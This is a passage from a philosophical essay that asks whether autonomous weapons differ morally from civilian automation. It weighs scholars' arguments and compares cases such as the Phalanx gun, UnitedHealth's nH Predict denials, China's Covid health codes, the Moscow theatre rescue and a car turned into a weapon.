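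Armies, too, are public authorities. Chesterman compares autonomous weapons to mercenaries and notes that a state that hires private soldiers keeps its own legal obligations, and that some functions belong only to governments. This argument about legitimacy applies to the use of weapons.

The division is therefore more useful for classifying complaints than for classifying machines. The farmer's family could object that the weapon made a mistake, that a machine chose to kill him, and that a foreign government won't explain why. Better cameras might have prevented the mistake. A public inquiry and compensation would partly answer the complaint against the government. None of these would satisfy someone who thinks, as Sparrow does, that a person should have made the decision.

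## Do the differences count against automation, or against weapons of every kind?

Soldiers with rifles also kill farmers by mistake. They shoot on purpose, and the people they shoot at haven't agreed to it, gain nothing from it and will hide or disguise themselves if they can. The features that critics cite to distinguish autonomous weapons from driverless cars also distinguish a rifle from an ordinary car. These features may show only that weapons need more justification than cars, whoever or whatever controls them.

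### Two comparisons at once

| | Civilian | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | A driver takes a passenger home | An artillery crew shells a radar |
| **Machine** | A driverless taxi takes a passenger home | A Harpy finds a radar and dives on it |

The features that critics cite separate the two columns, and the artillery crew's attack has them as much as the Harpy's does. But automation is the change from the upper row to the lower one. Someone who accepts the taxi and the artillery but rejects the Harpy needs what statisticians call an interaction, meaning here a reason why replacing the human costs more in the lethal column than in the civilian one:

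interaction = (Harpy − artillery crew) − (taxi − driver)

Suppose we could score how morally bad each option is, giving the driver 2 points, the taxi 3, the artillery crew 20 and the Harpy 21. The Harpy has the worst score, but replacing the human adds one point both on the road and in war, so the interaction (the difference between the two increases) is zero. If the Harpy scored 30, replacing the human would add ten points in war and one on the road, and the interaction of nine would support the critic.

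A feature that all weapons share can magnify the moral difference between using a machine and using a person, but it can't create that difference by itself. For example, a weapon's mistakes often kill, while most driving mistakes cause only minor damage. This makes automation more harmful in war than on the road if machines make more mistakes than the people they replace, but it is a reason to automate weapons first if they make fewer. Soldiers also fall for decoys, so a critic who cites deception has to show that machines do so more often or with worse results.

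Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, makes the related demand that objections to autonomous weapons use criteria we can apply to every other class of weapon. People ask of many weapons whether they might upset the balance between nuclear powers, so that question is fair. Zając thinks people ask only of autonomous weapons whether anyone can use them honourably, and that this is a double standard. The demand is reasonable, but a critic can meet it by asking a new question of all weapons and finding that autonomous ones do worst. Artillery and landmines are good test cases.

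### "No killer robots, just us"

The philosophers Susanne Burri and Michael Robillard deny that automation makes killing worse in principle. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), Robillard argues that if a weapon isn't a moral agent, the people who built and launched it are responsible for any harm they should have foreseen. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like a malfunction in any other weapon. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, and it may have rights, so sending it to war could wrong it. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the journal article behind this argument, Robillard accuses critics of imagining a machine that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them, which he considers incoherent.

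Robillard suspects that autonomous weapons carry out decision procedures that people designed and are not agents themselves. On this view, the only agents involved are people, and it makes no moral difference whether the procedures are carried out by software or by an office building full of workers.

Skerker and colleagues reply that a machine could fall in between, following the rules of war without understanding why a life matters. The idea is coherent, since a dog can choose whom to bite without being morally responsible. Skerker and colleagues think that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked. Robillard could answer that the handlers would be responsible. The two sides would then disagree about whether it matters that something other than a person picked the victim, and Robillard's dilemma doesn't settle that.

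Skerker and colleagues also object to treating the designers as the killers, because if engineers were parties to the martial contract, an enemy could permissibly kill a retired engineer for having helped design an aircraft 30 years earlier. This is a problem for blaming designers alone, but Robillard also holds the weapon's users responsible. A commenter on Robillard's post raised a more practical difficulty. So many people contribute to what a learning weapon does that nobody may be able to work out each person's share. The same is true of the office building and of a car company.

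Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, rejects the claim that a targeting decision is always flawed simply because a machine made it. Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, summarises Burri's replies to four objections. One is that nobody can write morality down as rules. Burri answers that the weapon doesn't need sophisticated moral judgment if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise targets that it is permissible to attack. She also rejects the comparison between the weapon and a sociopathic soldier kept in check only by his superiors, because the argument is supposed to be about a machine that chooses perfectly.

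Burri's reply about responsibility is weaker. She imagines a programmer who hides the fact that the software is unpredictable, and calls this reckless. Arandjelović points out that this programmer foresaw the danger, whereas the objection concerns harm that nobody foresaw. Leveringhaus gives a better answer, similar to Nyholm's, that commanders know such a weapon is unpredictable and choose to use it anyway.

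The remaining objection is that machines kill heartlessly, and Burri partly concedes this. If a soldier fighting for a just cause is in very little danger, she thinks the morally best killing is one in which the soldier feels the weight of the decision and kills with empathy. She would still let an army send a machine to remove the remaining danger. Her concession gives critics a small objection to automating killing that doesn't apply to driving, because nobody needs a driver to feel the weight of each turn. Arandjelović objects that sparing soldiers the trauma of killing, which Riesen also stressed, is a reason to send a machine.

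Armies gave up much of this empathy before they had autonomous weapons. Leveringhaus mentions the NATO pilots in the Kosovo war who dropped bombs from 15,000 feet without seeing their targets. Gunners, too, often don't know whom they will hit. Leveringhaus concludes that either all such killing threatens human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

### Mercy and refusal

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot but held his fire. He admitted he was a poor shot, but said the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to shoot fascists, he wrote, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

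Leveringhaus argues in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) that autonomous weapons are bad because they replace human agency, which includes the ability not to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky add in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, and soldiers pass up many. Machines might always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

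Soldiers can show mercy by sparing people they are permitted to kill, and automating the decision can remove that mercy. A careful driverless taxi involves no such loss, because drivers have no permission to hit people in the first place. But judges and insurance clerks can be lenient, so some civilian automation involves a similar loss.

Artillery already reduces the opportunity for mercy. Gunners firing at a map reference can't see the people they might kill, though they can refuse to fire, and a bomber pilot still has to press the button. Once a soldier has buried a mine, nobody can spare the person who steps on it. Similarly, an officer can refuse to launch an autonomous weapon, but once it has been launched, nobody can spare the particular person it finds. Leveringhaus accepts that, by this standard, many established weapons are more troubling than people assume.

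Zając thinks it is wrong to demand mercy for enemy soldiers, because mercy puts other people in danger. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the threshold for firing, that a spared fighter has a one in nine chance of killing one of the commander's soldiers. On average, sparing nine fighters then saves nine lives and leads to one death. That looks worthwhile if all lives count equally, and a man who needs both hands to hold up his trousers is less dangerous than most fighters. Zając can answer that the fighters have lost their right not to be attacked, while the soldier who dies may have done nothing to lose his. On McMahan's view, who has lost that right depends on which side's war is just.

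Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never acts from fear or hatred. Suppose that real soldiers spare 20 people they could lawfully kill and unlawfully kill 30 others. A machine that attacked everyone the law allowed, and nobody else, would kill the 20 and spare the 30, so 10 fewer people would die. If the soldiers instead spared 30 and unlawfully killed 20, they would kill 10 fewer people than the machine. Mercy is therefore only part of the comparison, and its importance depends on how real soldiers behave.

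Shany and Shereshevsky would reply that they value the choice itself. They think part of human dignity is the sense that nobody's fate is fixed in advance, and that even a soldier's whim keeps the outcome open. But a weapon could be programmed to spare one lawful target in twenty at random. Its targets could hope to survive, yet this hardly seems to replace Orwell's decision to hold back because of something he saw in the man. If a soldier's whim is worth more than random selection by a machine, the reason can't be that it keeps the outcome open.

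They concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker if engineers built machines that held back as people do. They see few signs that states plan to build such machines. An army could program a weapon to ignore half-dressed men, but it couldn't list in advance every sight that might make a soldier hesitate.

Refusal can protect civilians as well as soldiers. A commander who wants a village massacred needs people willing to do it. Artillery already reduces how many are needed, because a gun crew is smaller than an infantry company, and a fleet of autonomous weapons might need almost nobody. Hospitals also rely on refusal, for example when a nurse won't give a dose that is obviously wrong, but that nurse is catching a mistake the hospital wants caught, while a soldier who refuses to join a massacre is defying what the commander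 intends.

### Judging who someone is

A machine that replaces a soldier has to judge whom it may attack, which an automated taxi never has to do. If the machine is worse at this than the soldier was, the critic has an objection to combining automation with weapons, beyond any objection to either one alone.

A shell can't make this judgment, but armies may still use shells because a person can make it shortly before firing. With a mine, nobody looks at the victim. An autonomous weapon examines its target, but perhaps hours after a person last looked at the area.

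In some places it is easy to judge whether a target is lawful. Zając describes drones that attack aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian flights. In combat beyond visual range, the crew of a modern fighter can't surrender except by bailing out, so every hostile aircraft in the zone is a lawful target. Burri has this kind of restricted use in mind. The need to judge people's status therefore counts heavily against sending an autonomous weapon into a town, but hardly at all against using one in closed airspace. Zając still suspects that many designs, especially those that learn from examples, would fail realistic tests, and that for a time all of them might.

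Armies may also be tempted to use a weapon that can tell people apart where they wouldn't use a cruder one. Leveringhaus discusses the hypothesis that precise weapons have made armies more reckless, because commanders trust them enough to use them over crowded cities. But commanders face the same temptation with guided bombs dropped by human pilots.

### Scale and speed

Leveringhaus points out that an armed system can do far more damage than any single soldier. A howitzer can too, and a faulty medical program can misread scans in hundreds of hospitals. But automation removes the need for a person to attend to each attack. Riflemen have to aim every shot, which limits how many people a small group can kill. Mines removed that limit long ago, since a few soldiers can lay thousands of them.

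A company that runs driverless taxis can normally call them back, but autonomous weapons left over from a war may be harder to recover. Leveringhaus worries that they could be more dangerous than old mines, which stay where they are, and asks how anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas.

Speed is partly an argument for automation. Skerker and colleagues think people may one day be too slow to fight effectively, and a car that brakes sooner is safer. But quick reactions are riskier between enemies. Two taxis meeting at a crossing both try to avoid a collision, while two hostile automated weapons may each treat the other's reaction as an attack and fire again before any officer can intervene. Artillery duels escalate too, but the crews need time to reload and someone can order them to stop, and a mine does not respond to attacks at all.

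The strategic danger that Zając takes most seriously is that autonomous weapons might attack a country's nuclear forces, perhaps by accident. Only some kinds of autonomous weapon could do this, so Zając doubts that preventing it requires a ban on all of them.

### Nobody on the target's side to correct the machine

When software makes a decision about someone in civilian life, other people can often correct it. The Strategy Bridge notes that European Union law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In war, the soldier or drone operator may be the last person who could notice a mistake.

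Suppose a program makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and a human checker catches half of them. In a clinic, patients and later tests catch 90% of the errors that are left, so removing the checker raises the number of uncaught errors from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000. In an air attack, nobody catches the errors that are left, so removing the checker raises the number from 5 to 10. Removing the checker therefore causes ten times as many extra errors in the attack as in the clinic, and each may kill someone. To do as well without the checker, the program could make no more than five errors per 1,000.

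People under shellfire can't correct gunners 20 kilometres away either, and The Strategy Bridge observes that an Islamic State fighter hit by a bomb would not know whether a person or a machine had chosen him. But an observer who sees the shells landing among civilians can tell the gunners to stop. Nobody watches over a mine and stops it in this way, so the objection applies to mines at least as strongly as to autonomous weapons.

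Replacing a soldier with a machine removes the most protection where the soldier would have been close enough to listen. At a checkpoint, for example, a farmer can shout who he is and hold up his shovel to show that it isn't a gun. If an army sent a machine there instead, it could have a remote operator watch and call off an attack. That would restore much of the lost protection if the radio link held and the operator had time to look.

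## What do cases that mix the features show?

Cases that have only some of the four features critics cite are more useful for identifying which feature makes the moral difference. We can't identify it by comparing weapons with a driverless taxi, because most weapons have all four features and the taxi has few of them.

### Guns that shoot at missiles

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, identifies which are threats and fires up to 75 rounds a second. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. Sailors can override the gun, but *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that missile interceptors still count as autonomous weapons on the usual definition.

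The two sides' interests are completely opposed, and deception is routine. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on a nearby American frigate fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri.

The Phalanx gun does not target people, and hardly anyone wants to ban it. Opposed interests and deception therefore don't seem to make automation objectionable by themselves. They make accidents more likely, but the sailors whom the gun protects are usually the most exposed to those accidents. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx shot down a target drone, kept firing as it fell, and killed an officer on another American ship. In 1987, Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on USS Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby and never fired.

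The Phalanx gun avoids targeting people only if the object it fires at is a missile. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. People made that decision and fired missiles rather than a Phalanx, but an automatic system could make the same mistake. Lundgren and Wood add that debris from a destroyed target can fall on inhabited areas.

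### Insurers that refuse to pay

A health insurer that refuses a claim uses no force and doesn't want the patient to get worse. But it saves money by refusing, so its interests partly oppose the patient's. Their interests still overlap somewhat, because refusing useless treatment keeps premiums down.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how many days of further care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. UnitedHealth and Humana sell Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of America's public insurance for older people. Lawsuits accuse both companies of letting the program's predictions override doctors' judgment.

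The first plaintiff against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the fractures, the appeals on his behalf and that his care after the denial was not covered, but denies nearly all the accusations.

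No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made any of these decisions. In 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but kept two contract claims, because the plan's documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not the source code. The order also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding is about timing, and the company may have made other changes that raised the rate. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, schedules the case to be ready for trial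 around December 2027, but Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) has since reopened some of the earlier deadlines.

In August 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky let claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract go ahead against Humana (Bloomberg Law, *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that Humana punished staff who departed from the program's predictions, and that it pays whenever an appeal reaches a judge so that nobody examines the program. The court had to take these allegations as true at that stage, so its ruling doesn't confirm them (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). In the *Rule 26F Report* (2025), Humana called the allegations "categorically false" and said that doctors make every denial individually. The plaintiffs have not yet won the right to represent a class,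 and told the court in May 2026 that they needed more time to ask for it (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

Potter traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate to the complaint against UnitedHealth, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients challenged were overturned, but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Suppose there were 100,000 denials, 200 appeals and 180 successes. If a successful appeal shows that the denial was wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because nobody checked the other 99,800 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely too high. But if so few patients appeal, wrongful denials cost the insurer very little.

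Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans, whether or not they use AI, give a firmer minimum. In 2023 the plans denied 3.2 million requests. According to Potter, patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers or outside reviewers therefore reversed roughly a tenth of all denials.

Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. If the target applied to each patient, staff could have extended a predicted 20-day stay by only about five hours. If it applied to the average, they could have given one patient more days only by giving others fewer. Either way, a doctor might sign every decision and still have little freedom to disagree with the program.

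### What the rules on insurers require

There are few federal rules on insurers' use of AI. In April 2025, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, declined to finalise proposed guardrails for AI in Medicare Advantage (CMS, 2025), although it has set some limits in guidance (Holland & Knight, 2026). By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions (Digital Health Insights). Connecticut announced rules for its state employees' health plans in September (Golvala, 2026).

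State laws usually don't apply to employers that insure their own workers, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Federal vs. state AI rules* explains. Congress is considering AI legislation (KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026), which might simplify matters for insurers but could also weaken patients' protection. An executive order has threatened legal action against state AI laws, but National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that such an order can't override them.

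The government is also testing this kind of software in Medicare, where AI reviews some treatments before the program agrees to pay for them. Officials say this can reduce fraud and costs, while doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous" (Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The trial's contractors receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they too gain from refusals.

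Under California's rule on medical refusals, a program may approve care by itself but may not refuse it. An equivalent rule for weapons would let software cancel an attack but never start one. People who want such a rule are asking for something that a civilian regulator already demands, and for a similar reason. In both cases, the side that controls the software gains from one answer, and someone else is harmed if that answer is wrong.

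### Software that confines people

In 2020 Chinese cities introduced phone apps that gave residents a green, yellow or red code, based partly on their travel and contacts. A red code usually meant quarantine, and people needed a green one to board a train or enter many buildings. The confinement was deliberate, nobody could refuse it, and much of the benefit went to other people. Some residents tried to deceive the system with old screenshots of green codes.

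Quarantine therefore has every feature on the critics' list to a considerable degree, yet many people accept it in a serious epidemic. One reason is that someone confined this month is protected next month when others are confined. Another is that quarantine normally ends within weeks.

In June 2022, people whose savings were frozen in rural banks travelled to Zhengzhou, in Henan province, to demand their money. Their health codes turned red, although they had no known exposure to the virus. Officials had marked 1,317 depositors this way, and the city later punished five officials. The app worked as before and led to the same kind of confinement, but the confinement no longer protected anyone's health. Better software would not have made this acceptable, because the officials had deliberately entered false information.

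In 2006 Virginia began using a score on the Static-99, a ten-question checklist, to pick out convicted sex offenders whom the state might detain for compulsory treatment after their prison sentences. The checklist is simple enough to score by hand, and a court makes the final decision. The prisoner wants to go home and the state wants to protect other people, so their interests are mostly opposed. But he can hardly manipulate his score, which depends mainly on his age and criminal record. For the same reason, he can do little to correct the score by showing that he has changed.

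### A car used as a weapon

In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet and cut its power on a motorway, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Nobody seems to have combined the two by sending a commercial driverless car into a crowd, but Dombrovszki uses the possibility to challenge the assumption that a car always does less damage than a weapon.

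An attacker who steered the car remotely would be using it much as the man in Nice used his lorry. An attacker might instead change the software. A driverless car's planner heavily penalizes hitting a pedestrian. If the attacker turned that penalty into a reward, the car would select and attack people without further help. It would then be an autonomous weapon, with the same cameras and almost the same program as before.

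All four features would appear as soon as the car's purpose changed, so they depend on how people use a machine and only partly on its design. But the attack would be no better with a person at the wheel. It is monstrous because it kills people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked. Police might do nothing wrong if they sent the same empty car through a locked gate to reach a gunman.

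### Rescuers who hit the people they rescue

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and threatened to kill them. Russian forces pumped in an anaesthetic gas and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. The hostages had not agreed to it, but they wanted to be rescued, and the rescuers wanted them to live.

Roughly one hostage in seven died. If each hostage was more likely than that to die without the raid, the raid was in their interest beforehand, even though it killed some of them. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that the decision to use the gas did not violate the right to life, but that the poorly prepared rescue and medical care did. That distinction seems reasonable, because people who benefit from a risk may still have a serious complaint if the rescuers could easily have reduced it.

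By contrast, the rescuers intended to harm the militants, who had not consented and would not benefit, and the two sides' interests were opposed. A militant could also have tried to pass as a hostage. Every feature that critics cite was present, yet few people would object to shooting a militant who was about to set off a bomb. Soldiers also shot militants whom the gas had already made unconscious, which is much harder to defend if they were no longer a threat.

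NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo was meant to protect the province's Albanians. In April its pilots killed about 70 Albanian refugees after mistaking their convoy for military vehicles. The pilots were flying high to avoid Serbian air defences, and an uncrewed aircraft could have flown lower. Automation might therefore be easier to justify in a rescue than in an ordinary attack, although a remotely piloted drone could also fly lower.

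### Which feature does the work?

| Case | Is harm to people intended? | Do they agree or benefit? | Are interests opposed? | Is deception likely? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship gun against a missile | No | The crew benefits | Yes | Yes | Not if a stray shot kills |
| Insurer's program | The refusal is, illness isn't | They joined the plan, and may pay lower premiums | Partly | Sometimes, by clinics | Money can be repaid, but missed care may do lasting damage |
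| Quarantine app | Confinement is | No consent, but shared protection | Partly | Sometimes | It ends, but the time is lost |
| Same app against depositors | Confinement is | Neither | Yes | Sometimes | It ends, but the time is lost |
| Score used for compulsory treatment | Confinement is | No consent, and perhaps some benefit from treatment | Mostly | Rarely | Lost years can't be returned |
| Driverless car sent into a crowd | Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes, once people know | No |
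| Rescue: the hostages | No | No consent, but a benefit if the raid lowers their risk | No | Rarely | No |
| Rescue: the captors | Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes | No |

The two uses of the quarantine app give the clearest comparison, because the software and the type of confinement are the same in both. In the second use, the people confined no longer share in any benefit, and officials confine them in order to defeat them. The hostages' case also suggests that benefit matters a great deal, since people tolerate a deadly risk to someone if it is the best way to save that person.

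Opposed interests and deception seem to work differently. Neither wrongs anybody in the ship gun case. With insurers, opposed interests give us reason to distrust whoever sets the program's threshold and counts its mistakes. Deception makes test results less reliable. Both features weaken the safeguards against wrongful harm, so they matter most when the people who might suffer that harm get nothing in return.

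We should be careful about using the table to give each feature a fixed weight. *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, criticises the assumption that if a factor makes a difference in one pair of cases, it must make the same difference everywhere. Opposed interests hardly matter when a gun targets a missile, but they matter a lot when an insurer makes a decision about a patient. If each feature added a fixed amount of wrongness, the gun's complete conflict of interests should trouble us more than the insurer's partial one.

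The captors are the hardest case for the view that the four features settle the matter, because they have all four but have also made themselves liable to attack. The features show that force needs a justification, and liability can provide one. A critic of autonomous weapons therefore needs to give a further argument about combatants or focus on the civilians whom the weapons hit.

### A cluster without a sharp line

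The features vary in degree. A patient may have accepted an insurer's terms without reading them, and a contractor may keep a small or a large share of what it saves. Anyone drawing a line between weapons and civilian systems would have to decide how much of each feature is enough. The insurer and the quarantine app would be close to that line on some features and far from it on others.

The four features could still form a cluster, meaning that they tend to occur together although no single one is essential. Lundgren and Wood take a similar view of the term "autonomous weapon", proposing a family of definitions for different purposes instead of a single definition. But regulators may need a sharp line, and they can draw one for practical reasons without implying a sharp moral difference, as they do with speed limits.

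If the features come in degrees, then the more a civilian system has a feature, the more strongly the objection based on that feature should apply. An insurer that profits from refusing claims should have to let outsiders check a random sample of its refusals, including those that nobody appealed, and an army should have to allow the same for its attacks. But the insurer doesn't set out to injure anyone, so an objection to intentional killing doesn't apply to it.

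Defenders of a special rule for weapons can reply that weapons usually have all four features, while civilian systems have one or two, and that nobody can undo a death. The combination matters, because the features reinforce one another. Deception causes mistakes, opposed interests give the attacker less reason to look for those mistakes, and the civilians harmed by them may gain nothing from the attack.

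But "usually" allows for exceptions, such as the ship gun, which is a weapon outside the cluster. The cluster also includes the car sent into a crowd. The reply therefore supports strict rules for particular *uses*, above all attacks on people in places where civilians live, rather than for everything a navy or army would call an autonomous weapon. Even for those uses, the critic must show that an autonomous weapon is worse than a rifle.

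Systems other than weapons can also cause permanent harm. Taxis kill people by accident, and a patient who misses weeks of rehabilitation may never walk again, even if she later wins her appeal and gets her money back. A weapon aimed at people is unusual because it can cause permanent harm by working correctly.

That is a good reason to wait before firing when waiting adds little risk. The staff of an enemy headquarters will probably still be there in ten minutes, and a second look might reveal the cleaners. The crew of the Stark had less time than that, and 37 people died when their gun did not fire, so holding fire can also lead to deaths that cannot be reversed.
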